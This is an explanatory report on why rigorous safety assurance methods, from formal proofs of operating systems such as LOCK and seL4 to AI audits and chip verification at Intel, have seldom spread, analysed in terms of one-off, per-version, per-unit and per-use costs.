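# Safety assurance methods that cost too much to apply widely

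## What safety assurance is and the four ways it costs money

Safety assurance is work that produces evidence that a system is safe, as distinct from the work of building it. Crash tests, bridge inspections and mathematical proofs about computer programs are all assurance. Some of the most rigorous methods have mostly stayed in a few industries or products. For example, programmers have proved the core of an operating system correct, carmakers have fitted several kinds of sensor to one vehicle, and teams of testers have spent months trying to make a single AI model misbehave. The usual explanation for why such methods haven't spread is that they cost too much. Checking that explanation requires knowing what kind of cost is meant and who would have borne the harm of an accident.

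### Evidence, claims and safety features

According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, the term "assurance" came from accountancy and later spread to fields such as quality management and cyber security. Engineers have a more exact definition in the international standard vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), where assurance means "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim here is a true-or-false statement about a definite property, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "On a dry road this car stops from 100 km/h within 40 metres, for its first 50,000 kilometres" is a claim in this sense, but "This car is safe" is not, because it doesn't state a definite property, conditions or a time. Evidence for a claim can come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits, and an argument has to connect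 that evidence to the claim.

Several industries put the argument and the evidence in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service, so some of the expense continues long after the product goes on sale.

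Safety assurance is different from a safety feature. An airbag is a safety feature because it reduces injuries, while the crash test that shows it inflates in time is assurance. The test prevents harm only if people act on the result, by repairing a fault, delaying a launch or withdrawing a product. The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, separates functional requirements, which describe what a product must do, from assurance requirements, which concern the grounds for believing that the product does it.

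Some equipment both makes a system safer and helps show that it is safe. One example is redundancy, which means adding components that do the same job so that one failure does not cause an accident. A car with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can still brake for a pedestrian whom the camera misses. The lidar also helps with assurance, because a disagreement between the two sensors shows that one is wrong, and because a second sensor can make the whole system far easier to test.

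The cost of testing without that last effect shows most clearly how large it is. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, estimated how much data it would take to show directly that a car's AI perception is safer than a human driver. German drivers in 2019 covered at least 250 million kilometres per death. On the most favourable assumptions, a direct demonstration would have needed 1.5 trillion labelled images, and the labelling alone would have cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

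Redundancy helps because the failure probabilities of independent components multiply. Suppose the target is at most one missed pedestrian in 100 million encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 million encounters without a miss. If two sensors fail independently, the tester only needs to show that each misses at most one in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 encounters per sensor, or 74,000 in all. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. Using different sensors lowered the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full reduction. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as thick fog, disables several redundant components at once.

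### Four kinds of cost

A *one-off cost* arises once per design, however many copies people make or use. The maker of a child car seat destroys a few seats in crash tests and can then sell a million of the same model.

A *per-version cost* must be paid again each time the system changes or a new version is released. A restaurant that has checked its dishes for allergens must check again when the cook changes a recipe. For AI, this cost recurs quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because the models, the software around them and users' behaviour all change. They call their price estimates loose and very uncertain. A limited audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to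 $600,000, and a deeper one lasting many months, with access to internal documents and staff, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous oversight could cost several million dollars a year.

A *per-unit cost* recurs for every copy, vehicle, site or deployment. A manufacturer of gas cylinders pressure-tests each one, so making more cylinders means doing more tests. Lidar is also a per-unit cost because every car needs its own.

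A *per-use cost* recurs each time the system runs. A pharmacist who checks every prescription before handing over the medicine spends time on every customer. The AI counterpart is a program that screens each query to a model. Such a check is a borderline case of what engineers usually mean by assurance, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary does not cover services in continuous operation. The screening program is partly a safety feature, because it can block a harmful answer, and partly assurance, because its records are evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

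Many methods combine several of these costs. The proof of an operating system is mostly a one-off cost, but programmers have to repair the proof when they change the code, which adds a per-version cost. It matters which cost is largest, because as the number of copies and uses grows, a one-off cost is spread over more of them, while the total per-use cost rises.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, divided the expense slightly differently in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. An alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended, so the term covers building as well as assurance. One of Leike's three is the performance tax, a per-use cost. This is a loss of ability, which he proposed to measure by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better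 one, the tax is 100%. Another is the development tax, a one-off or per-version cost that covers researchers, human feedback and computing during training. Leike's rough guess of this tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on.

The remaining tax is time to deployment. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three months, once OpenAI could reuse data and code. In the fourfold division this delay is a per-version cost, which the company bears as lost sales while the model waits for release. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch cheaply to another supplier.

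### When a method is worth buying

A company that weighs the matter purely by expected profit buys an assurance method when

cost of the method < reduction in accident probability × private loss.

The *private loss* is the part of an accident's harm that the company itself has to bear, for example compensation, repairs and lost customers. The *external loss* is the part that falls on others and that the company does not pay for. For society as a whole the right-hand side must include both:

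cost of the method < reduction in accident probability × (private loss + external loss).

The American judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Hand considered a party negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden was smaller than the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of that injury. He counted the whole injury, including the part that a company left to itself would ignore because others bear it.

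Suppose a company operates delivery robots. A testing method would cost it $2 million a year and lower the yearly probability of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. Such an accident does $250 million of harm, of which the company would bear $60 million and the injured and the public would bear $190 million. The method is worth 0.02 × $60 million, or $1.2 million a year, to the company, so the company declines it. It is worth 0.02 × $250 million, or $5 million a year, to society, well above the price. The company would change its mind if the price fell below $1.2 million, if its own loss from an accident rose above $100 million, or if somebody else paid a little over $800,000 of the yearly bill. At $6 million a year, the method would cost more than it is worth even to society, and the company would be right to decline it, so failing to use an expensive method is not always neglect.

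AI systems can cause large losses to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without their consent, which harms the victim in ways the product's price does not reflect. Companies have the least reason to spend on safety where harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

A company's incentive to spend on safety can also differ from its customers'. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In the basic model, those firms bear the full cost of accidents, and the provider gains from safer AI only through the fees it can negotiate. Those fees capture only part of what the extra safety is worth, so the provider may spend too little. The competing firms, however, generally spend more on safety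 than would maximise the industry's total profit. These results are theoretical and concern lower-impact errors such as bad advice or toxic language, not catastrophes.

The rule simplifies the decision. A company can usually find out what a method costs, but it often has to guess how much the method reduces the probability of an accident, and for very rare accidents nobody can measure the reduction directly. Assurance may also win customers who insist on seeing evidence, and the income from them counts as a benefit. A company can also buy only part of a method. In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents falls ever more slowly as the amount of safety training data grows. If the avoidable part of that cost is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, for instance, halving it takes four times as much data. Under such conditions, a company may sensibly buy the cheap early part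 of a method and leave the rest.

### What becomes of expensive methods

An expensive method may be *abandoned*. It may be *confined to a niche* where accidents are unusually costly to the buyer or a rule requires the method, as has mostly happened with proved operating systems. Companies may have *replaced it with something cheaper*, which may supply the same evidence or only take the same place in the schedule. Or the method may have *revived when its price fell* because of better tools or mass production. The outcome can differ between markets, and use in a niche can make a later revival easier because it keeps some people in practice.

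None of these outcomes proves that cost was the cause. A company can blame cost even when it dropped a method because the method did not work or no customer had asked for it. Three tests help to tell whether cost was the real reason.

A cost estimate made at the time of the decision, preferably compared with an estimate of the benefit, is much better evidence than a recollection years later. The estimate may still be too high, because the party that would have had to pay may have had an interest in inflating it.

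Another is whether the method worked. If it missed the faults it was supposed to find, or if nobody could carry it out, a lower price would not have helped. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most demanding levels of audit they propose would cost several million dollars a year, and no company had bought one by January 2026. But they also judged at that time that the second-highest level was at least very difficult and the highest was infeasible, so the absence of such audits is little evidence that the price was too high.

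The most informative test is whether use rose where the price fell or where someone else paid, such as a government or a large customer. If use stays flat at a much lower price, the obstacle was probably something other than cost. However, other things tend to change at the same time as the price. Leike pointed out that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which gained wider adoption, but added that this was only a correlation because the products also differed in other ways. The same difficulty arises when a regulator makes a method compulsory while it is getting cheaper. There are good grounds for blaming cost if a method passes all three tests, but passing only the test of a costing at the time shows just that somebody thought it expensive.

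## Formal proof and the high-security ratings that required it

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a tiny program that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and one with 8 and 16, together run every line and find no errors, yet the program crashes on −1 and 0 because it divides by zero. Any tester would soon think of that case, but nobody can be sure of having thought of every such case in a program of several thousand lines.

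For decades the US military was a leading customer for these proofs. In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and the armed forces wanted to keep secret and unclassified material on one machine without leaks. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that an expert panel told the Air Force in 1972 that it was losing $100 million a year for lack of such machines, and proposed an $8 million research programme. Customers could see whether a computer had security features but not whether it leaked, so the government later set up a rating scheme whose top class required formal proof.

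### From security policy to code

The work starts with a security policy, a mathematical statement of what the system must never allow. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a government research contractor, wrote the policy that came to dominate the field. It gives every file and every process (a program while it runs) a level such as unclassified, secret or top secret. In simplified form it has two rules:

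- a process may read a file only if level(process) ≥ level(file);
- a process may write to a file only if level(file) ≥ level(process).

The second rule looks strange, because people with access to secrets write unclassified letters every day. It is meant to stop a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly copying classified data into a file that anyone can read.

Mathematicians then write a formal specification of every operation the system offers to programs, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, and prove that none of these operations can break the policy. Bell and LaPadula found that they can consider each operation separately. If the system starts in a secure state, and every operation leads from a secure state only to another secure state, then no sequence of operations can break the policy. A system with 60 operations therefore needs 60 arguments,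 although a tester could try an unlimited number of sequences. For an operation that opens a file for reading, the mathematicians have to show that it compares the two levels before granting access, and that it has no side effects that would break the policy, such as changing the file's label.

A proof that a system follows its security policy is worthless if the policy is faulty. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that answers any request by lowering every file and process to the lowest security level, so that everyone can read everything. He claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this system too, though whether that refutes their model is disputed. Practical systems also need exceptions to the policy. The program that manages printing must handle documents of all levels, so designers exempt it from the second rule and have to verify it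 separately.

Some leaks bypass the rules. A process with access to secrets can leak them by repeatedly opening and closing an unclassified file. A second process, which keeps trying to write to that file, can tell when it is locked and so receives the secrets one bit at a time. Engineers call this a covert channel. Later projects adopted a broader policy, noninterference, under which nothing that one group of users does may affect what another group can see.

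The last step is to show that the code does what the specification describes. The most complete early example is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished verifying in 2009. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise the whole system. Klein and colleagues wrote three descriptions of the kernel and proved that each of the lower two conforms to the one above it. For the scheduler, which decides what runs next, the top description allows any program that is ready to run. The middle one sets an order of priority, and the bottom one is the actual code, written in the programming language C. The proof shows that every step the C code can take matches a step the top description permits.

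In their proof of seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware works, that the compiler translates the C code correctly, and that 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They verified only a single-processor version, and their proof does not rule out covert channels.

The top class in the US rating scheme required a proof that the specification met the security policy, but only a less formal check that the code matched the specification. The planners had originally hoped for more, but in the early 1980s specialists verified only about two to six lines of code per working day. At that pace, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken between 1,700 and 5,000 working days. MacKenzie and Pottinger also cite an estimate that fewer than 200 people could do the work.

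Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading proof programs, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof" because verifying a design proves nothing about the program that runs. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it, arguing that a proof about code is useless if the specification is wrong and that finding faults in the design brings the quickest gain. He added that by the time evaluators had finished with a system, its maker would be three or four versions ahead.

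### What the LOCK project paid for and found

Few companies publish what assurance costs them, but detailed records exist for LOCK, a secure operating system that Honeywell and its offshoot Secure Computing built for the National Security Agency (NSA). Federal contract rules required staff to record their hours against more than 300 tasks, and government auditors checked the records. Smith (2001) used them in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* to work out where the effort went between 1987 and 1992, when the project cost about $23 million.

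| Activity | Labour hours | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| System engineering | 28,848 | 14% |
| Security-critical software | 64,448 | 30% |
| Formal assurance of that software | 37,581 | 18% |
| Unix layer for users' programs | 18,250 | 9% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 9% |
| Assurance of the encryption | 6,582 | 3% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 17% |
| Total | 211,391 | 100% |

In the LOCK programme, formal assurance added 58% to the labour cost of the security-critical software. Across the whole programme, formal and cryptographic assurance together added 26% to software development labour, and formal assurance alone added about 22%. Smith thought 58% was somewhat too high as a relative figure because the comparison leaves out the software's share of system engineering and testing. The figure also excludes the official evaluation, which LOCK never completed.

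Proving theorems took the smallest part of the 37,581 hours. The team spent 21,635 hours writing specifications and lemmas, which are auxiliary statements used in proofs. It spent 9,217 hours matching the specification to the code and 6,729 on the proofs themselves, including the search for covert channels. The lemmas made up 61% of the formal text and served only to help the proof program. That program was so slow that one mathematician ran three proofs at once on three computers.

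Through formal work, LOCK's developers found 68% of the known flaws in its multilevel security mechanisms, which keep information at different classification levels apart. This work took 47% of the hours that Smith counted as assurance. The proofs uncovered 25% of the flaws in 8% of the hours, but those hours exclude the work of writing the specification, which the proofs required. Ordinary testing took 34% of the hours and revealed only 11% of these flaws.

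The comparison is unfair to testing, however. LOCK began as a research project that put formal work first, and its testers never systematically tried every kind of access at every security level. When engineers later ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms. The 68% is a share of the flaws known when it was calculated, and better testing would probably have lowered it. The project also matched its specification to code only for the data structures and two services, and more of that work might have raised the share.

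LOCK's successor, the Standard Mail Guard, passed e-mail between secret and unclassified military networks. Turning LOCK into this product cost about $9 million more over two years. In a 90-day study during that work, the developers, testers and assurance staff together found about 205 flaws. Only 24 (12%) concerned multilevel security, though the paper's abstract gives 14%. A security proof could not have caught most of the others, because the formal specification did not cover reliability or speed. The assurance team found 39 of the flaws (19%) with between a third and a half of the testers' effort.

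The neglected properties were decisive for this product. Smith reports that the formally assured LOCK was too unreliable for serious use, whereas military sites around the world adopted the heavily tested mail guard, whose acceptance test alone ran for more than 500 hours. The first version of the guard bypassed LOCK's multilevel security whenever it passed a message between networks, as any guard must. The proof therefore had little bearing on the product's security until engineers extended the policy to cover this bypass.

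Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who helped create the rating scheme, disputed that these figures were typical. He told Smith that other projects aiming at the top class had produced completely different numbers, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the process correctly. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, rejects this and notes that Schell had no documents to support it.

### seL4 and the price of a line of code

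The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, compared with roughly 116,000 lines in LOCK's security-critical part. The proof covers about 7,500 of seL4's lines and is 200,000 lines long. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the printed proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. People wrote the proof by hand, well before AI systems could write such proofs, and a computer checked it.

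Klein and colleagues estimate that the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of these went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and eleven into work specific to seL4. Design and programming took another two and a half. The often-quoted total of 25 person-years covers the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later discarded.

The published costs per line differ mainly because they include different parts of this labour. Most come from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*.

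| Price per line | What it covers |
|---|---|
| about $230 | An estimate for a similar kernel verified by the same team, at 8 to 10 person-years |
| under $350 | The 12 person-years that Klein attributes to the kernel's own verification |
| about $700 | All 25 person-years, with tools, libraries and discarded work |
| about $1,000 | A quoted price for conventional certification at a high level, not a cost of seL4 |

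The first three figures are consistent, since each implies roughly $200,000 to $250,000 per person-year. The $1,000 per line is a rule of thumb for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the international security standard. Trustworthy Systems multiplies it by seL4's 8,700 lines to estimate that conventional certification would cost $8.7 million, and adds that such certification would give less assurance than the proof.

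Klein, who led the seL4 proof and had an interest in it looking affordable, admits that comparing its cost with that of certification is not entirely fair. Certification includes work other than verification and deals mostly with security, whereas the proof covers everything the kernel does. He also concluded that the method was still too expensive for casual software development. Klein and colleagues expected that repeating both the kernel and the proof would take eight person-years, about twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance.

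Eleven person-years for 7,500 lines is about three lines per person per working day, within the range of two to six that specialists achieved in the early 1980s. The comparison is rough because the programs and the properties proved were different, but it suggests that better tools had made larger and deeper proofs possible without greatly reducing the work needed for each line.

Verification exposed 144 bugs in the C code that earlier testing had missed, out of 160 found in total. Many of the bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, though most were simple slips such as typing errors. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two upper descriptions, and roughly half of these concerned faults in the design or its algorithms.

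### Keeping the proof valid

The effort needed to update a proof for a new version of a program depends less on the size of the change than on how many other parts of the program it affects. This is because much of the work in a proof goes into invariants, statements that must always hold, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof. A change that might break an invariant can force the team to check that invariant again throughout the kernel.

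Small optimisations that did not change the kernel's visible behaviour took little effort to re-verify. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and program, and less than a person-week to prove. When the team added interrupts and separate memory areas for programs, the programming took several person-months and the new proof took between one and a half and two person-years, about 32% of all the verification effort up to then. A faster way for programs to reply to each other's messages affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions on which much of the proof depended. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

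The team saved some money because it no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code and then re-verify the result. But the proof files kept growing as the researchers added features and proved more properties, reaching about 500,000 lines by 2015. Formal proof is therefore better suited to small programs that seldom change. A company that rewrites central parts of its product every few months would repeatedly pay a large fraction of the initial cost of verification.

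### The Orange Book and its missing buyers

The US Department of Defense published its rating scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. Companies submitted commercial products, and a centre within the NSA evaluated them without any obligation to buy them. Each class kept the requirements of the classes below it and added more. The counts below add up the yearly figures in the table in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

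| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---:|
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control of access and a record of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof of this, made with an approved proof program | 4 |

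The total is 76 evaluations in 15 years, including repeat evaluations of new versions and evaluations of a few databases and network components. The scheme's founders had expected companies to pass C2 quickly, treat B1 as a training stage, and then compete to build systems in the upper classes. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

Digital Equipment, then a leading computer maker, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and aimed for an A1 rating. Programmers worked on a machine inside a locked cage within a locked laboratory, to prevent enemy agents from planting a hidden weakness. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 statements of code. Full field tests at customers' sites began in late 1989 and went well, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

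Lipner, the manager who made that decision, later wrote the scheme's history. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than selling the kernel at a loss. Some of his colleagues believed there were enough customers. But the VAX model they had built the kernel for was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers. It was also designed for many users sharing one machine, when offices were moving to individual workstations. Export controls would have hampered sales even to close allies.

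Honeywell had finished its own A1 system, SCOMP, several years earlier and sold fewer than 30. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at most 5% more customers than a B3 rating, so Honeywell gave up further formal work and aimed for B3. IBM built a system for class B2 and then gave it away to a security consulting firm.

A one-off development cost is high per copy when few copies are sold. If a project as expensive as LOCK had sold 30 copies, its development would have cost about $770,000 per copy. Formal assurance took about 15% of all hours recorded on LOCK, a total that includes management and hardware work, so leaving it out would have reduced the cost only to about $650,000 per copy. With 30,000 copies, the whole development, including formal proof, would have cost less than $800 per copy.

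The government then turned to a lower rating, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the NSA's evaluators promoted the slogan "C2 by '92". This policy seems to have worked. Companies completed 20 evaluations in all classes from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Most makers had their standard operating systems rated C2, so an agency could hardly buy one without the rating. The policy did not increase demand for proof, because C2 did not require any. Lipner records no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the shift to C2.

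### The Common Criteria

European governments had their own rating schemes, and a company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to pay for two evaluations. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme. European critics, above all in Britain, had objected that the Orange Book tied strong assurance to elaborate security features, which made systems larger and proofs harder. The new standard separated the two, so a simple product could seek a high level of assurance. It has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and the highest levels require formal specifications and proofs of the design. As in the Orange Book, evaluators use testing and inspection to check that the code matches the design.

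Even evaluations in the middle of this scale were costly. Using figures that US government auditors published in 2006, Smith estimates that an EAL4 evaluation, which involves no formal proof, cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took between 9 and 25 months. The member countries completed 200 to 300 evaluations a year from 2007 to 2013, but a very large share were at EAL4 and only a small share were above it. Smith also estimated that only 3% to 6% of the products that security magazines reviewed in 2003 and 2004 had passed an evaluation. Some companies had their products evaluated routinely, while others tried it once and decided that it cost too much for what it brought them.

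Doubts about the benefit grew as well. From the late 1990s, independent researchers who made a business of finding holes in commercial software showed that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) describes a card payment terminal whose advertising claimed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in its case, hook a paper clip onto a wire and record customers' PINs. When the researchers asked for the certification report, which should have been public, they were refused.

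By 2014 the Common Criteria member countries had largely lost faith in detailed examination of design documents and were moving to narrow lists of security features with a fixed test for each. Early that year the US authority stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not bring enough security to justify their cost, and it limited them to tests of specific functions. The United States had retreated from high assurance, but products were still being rated, with seventeen countries carrying out evaluations and nine more accepting the results.

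### Whether cost was the reason

Honeywell's 5% estimate is good evidence that cost mattered, because the company made it when deciding whether the extra sales would justify the price of an A1 rating. But the estimate is known only from a quoted account, and it is stronger evidence of weak demand than of a high price. Secure Computing left the LOCK evaluation unfinished for a more directly financial reason. The evaluators might have demanded expensive revisions, and the young company could not afford the risk. It had expected the NSA to pay, but when the time came the agency was not prepared to. The NSA still adopted the mail guard, based on the assurance documents and independent tests.

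In both LOCK and seL4, formal proof work exposed many faults of the kind it was meant to find. But the properties that the Orange Book required companies to prove were less useful. Banks worried mainly about unauthorised changes to their data, while the Orange Book concentrated on secrecy. Civilian customers had no system of clearances and did not want rules that users could not override. Even in the military, an experiment showed that an e-mail system based on Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable.

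B2 and B3, the classes just below A1, did not require a machine-checked proof, yet companies completed only six evaluations at B2 and five at B3, hardly more than the four at A1. If the cost of proof had been the main obstacle, many of the companies that avoided A1 should have sought B3 ratings instead. The shortage of buyers affected all the upper classes and probably discouraged companies more than the proof requirement did. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* likewise attributes the absence of multilevel security from commercial products to high development costs combined with a small community of users.

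Slow evaluation made the shortage worse. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, spent five years in detailed evaluation before receiving its A1 rating in 1991. Evaluators argued with companies over what the criteria meant and demanded design documents even for the lower classes, where the Orange Book required very little. By the time a product had its rating, unrated rivals offered newer technology at a lower price. Government buyers often announced strict security requirements and then waived them. The resulting low sales raised the price per copy, which drove away more buyers.

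The poor record of evaluated products under attack explains the retreat from the Common Criteria better than it explains the failure of A1. Most of those products had ratings that required no proof, and an evaluator who reads design documents may miss faults that a proof would expose. So few systems were rated A1 that there is little evidence of how well they resisted attack. Schell argued that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. NSA veterans spoke of one computer at the agency that had run for 20 years without one, though nobody has shown that it stayed secure.

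The NSA paid for LOCK's development, which led to a mail guard that military sites used for years. When the guard's hardware aged and its software was hard to move to newer machines, the agency chose not to fund a second round. It put its effort into SELinux, a version of an ordinary operating system with added access rules and no formal proof. A subsidy could therefore sustain formal proof in a niche, but only while the sponsor was willing to pay again for each generation of hardware.

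Most of the military found it cheaper to buy ordinary PCs, run a separate network for each level of secrecy, and carry disks between them or place a guard at the boundary. *NetTop 8 Years Later* describes how the NSA itself shifted in the late 1990s towards defending the edges of networks, watching for intruders and managing the remaining risk. The agency's advisory board warned that commercial technology that had never undergone such scrutiny now dominated the government's most sensitive systems.

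## Where formal proof became affordable: chips, cloud services and AI-written proofs

The makers of high-security operating systems paid for expensive proofs and then found few buyers. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification, lasted longer where a company would itself bear the cost of a hidden fault or could spread the cost of the work over very many copies or users. More recently, language models have made proofs much cheaper to write.

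### Chips after Intel's division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that computers with Intel's new Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The chip looked up part of each calculation in a table, and five of the entries wrongly held zero. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. Only about one random division in nine billion went wrong, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault.

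Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated once every 24 days for a heavier user and stopped shipping those computers. At first Intel replaced the chip only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After weeks of public anger, it offered a replacement to every owner and took a charge of about $475 million. The new policy made Intel bear a loss that would otherwise have fallen mostly on customers.

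Intel then hired proof specialists and applied formal verification to the arithmetic of later processors. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) reported that this work found over 100 bugs, about 20 of which would probably have escaped every other check before manufacture. For the later Core i7, Intel's engineers replaced conventional test campaigns with formal verification for the part of the processor that carries out instructions. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) put the effort at about 20 person-years.

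A proof that took 20 person-years, about as long as the seL4 proof, would cost $5 million at $250,000 per person-year. That is roughly 1% of Intel's charge for the division bug, or five cents per chip if Intel sold 100 million chips. Chip proofs also avoid much of the per-version cost of the seL4 proof, because engineers cannot change a chip's circuits after manufacture.

### Amazon's cloud services

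Amazon's cloud division rents out storage and computing, and a design fault in its storage service could destroy many customers' data at once. Customers would bear part of that loss, but Amazon would also lose business. Because Amazon runs the software itself, checking a design once protects everyone who uses the service.

Amazon's engineers began with model checking, which is cheaper than proof. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how teams wrote short models of their designs in a language called TLA+. A program called a model checker then explored every state that a small version of the design, such as one with three servers, could reach, including states in which a machine fails halfway through an operation. It found a fault in the database DynamoDB that could lose data after a particular sequence of 35 steps, which a tester would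 be unlikely to think of. Engineers learned the method in two to three weeks, and seven teams had used it by early 2014.

A model checker covers only the model, at the sizes it explores, so the programmers could still make mistakes when they turned the design into code. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a wider range of methods that partly closes this gap. One tool compares the records of running systems with the formal model. Amazon reserves full proof for small, critical components such as the language in which customers write access rules. The paper also reports that formal models let engineers shorten the commit protocol of the Aurora database from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without making it less safe. Since customers notice speed, the income from such improvements can pay for assurance even in years without an accident.

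Amazon has also paid for proofs of code that others use. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes how the firm Galois verified key properties of Amazon's encryption software, which protects data for hundreds of millions of users. In November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation launched a contest to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language, as the foundation describes in *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

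### Driverless trains and proofs that others can reuse

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its safety software exists in far fewer copies than a processor design, but a collision would have seriously harmed the operator and the manufacturer. The manufacturer, Matra, used the B method, in which programmers start from an abstract model that includes the safety rules and refine it into code, proving at each step that the new version satisfies the previous one.

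Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the line 14 software had 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. A program found most of the proofs automatically, but people had to guide about 8% of them, which took 7.1 person-months. For a later airport shuttle at Roissy, with 158,000 lines, people guided about 3% of the proofs, which took 4.6 person-months. The person-months don't include writing the models, which was a large task. Matra saved money by no longer testing each small piece of the proved code separately.

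A proof can benefit more people through reuse than through sales of one product. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. Every program compiled with CompCert benefits from those proofs.

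The seL4 kernel has been used similarly in aviation. In 2013 professional attackers hired by the US defence research agency DARPA gained enough control of the software on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter to crash it. Engineers then used seL4 to isolate the critical functions in separate compartments. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in a 2017 flight an attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe operation. Boeing's own engineers, who were not proof specialists, did most of the redesign. However, DARPA paid for the programme, and the proof of the kernel already existed. Galois writes in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that research money paid for celebrated proof projects, whereas an ordinary client compares a proof with everything else the same money could buy.

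### How language models change the price

A proof checker such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle goes through a proof step by step and rejects it if any step does not follow. Nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof, so even an unreliable author is useful. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

expected cost of a proof = *c* / *p*.

If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs 50 cents, a proof costs $25 on average. Without a checker, an expert might have to read all 50 attempts, which would cost $10,000 at $200 each. More attempts will not prove a false statement, but the failed ones often help the programmer find the bug.

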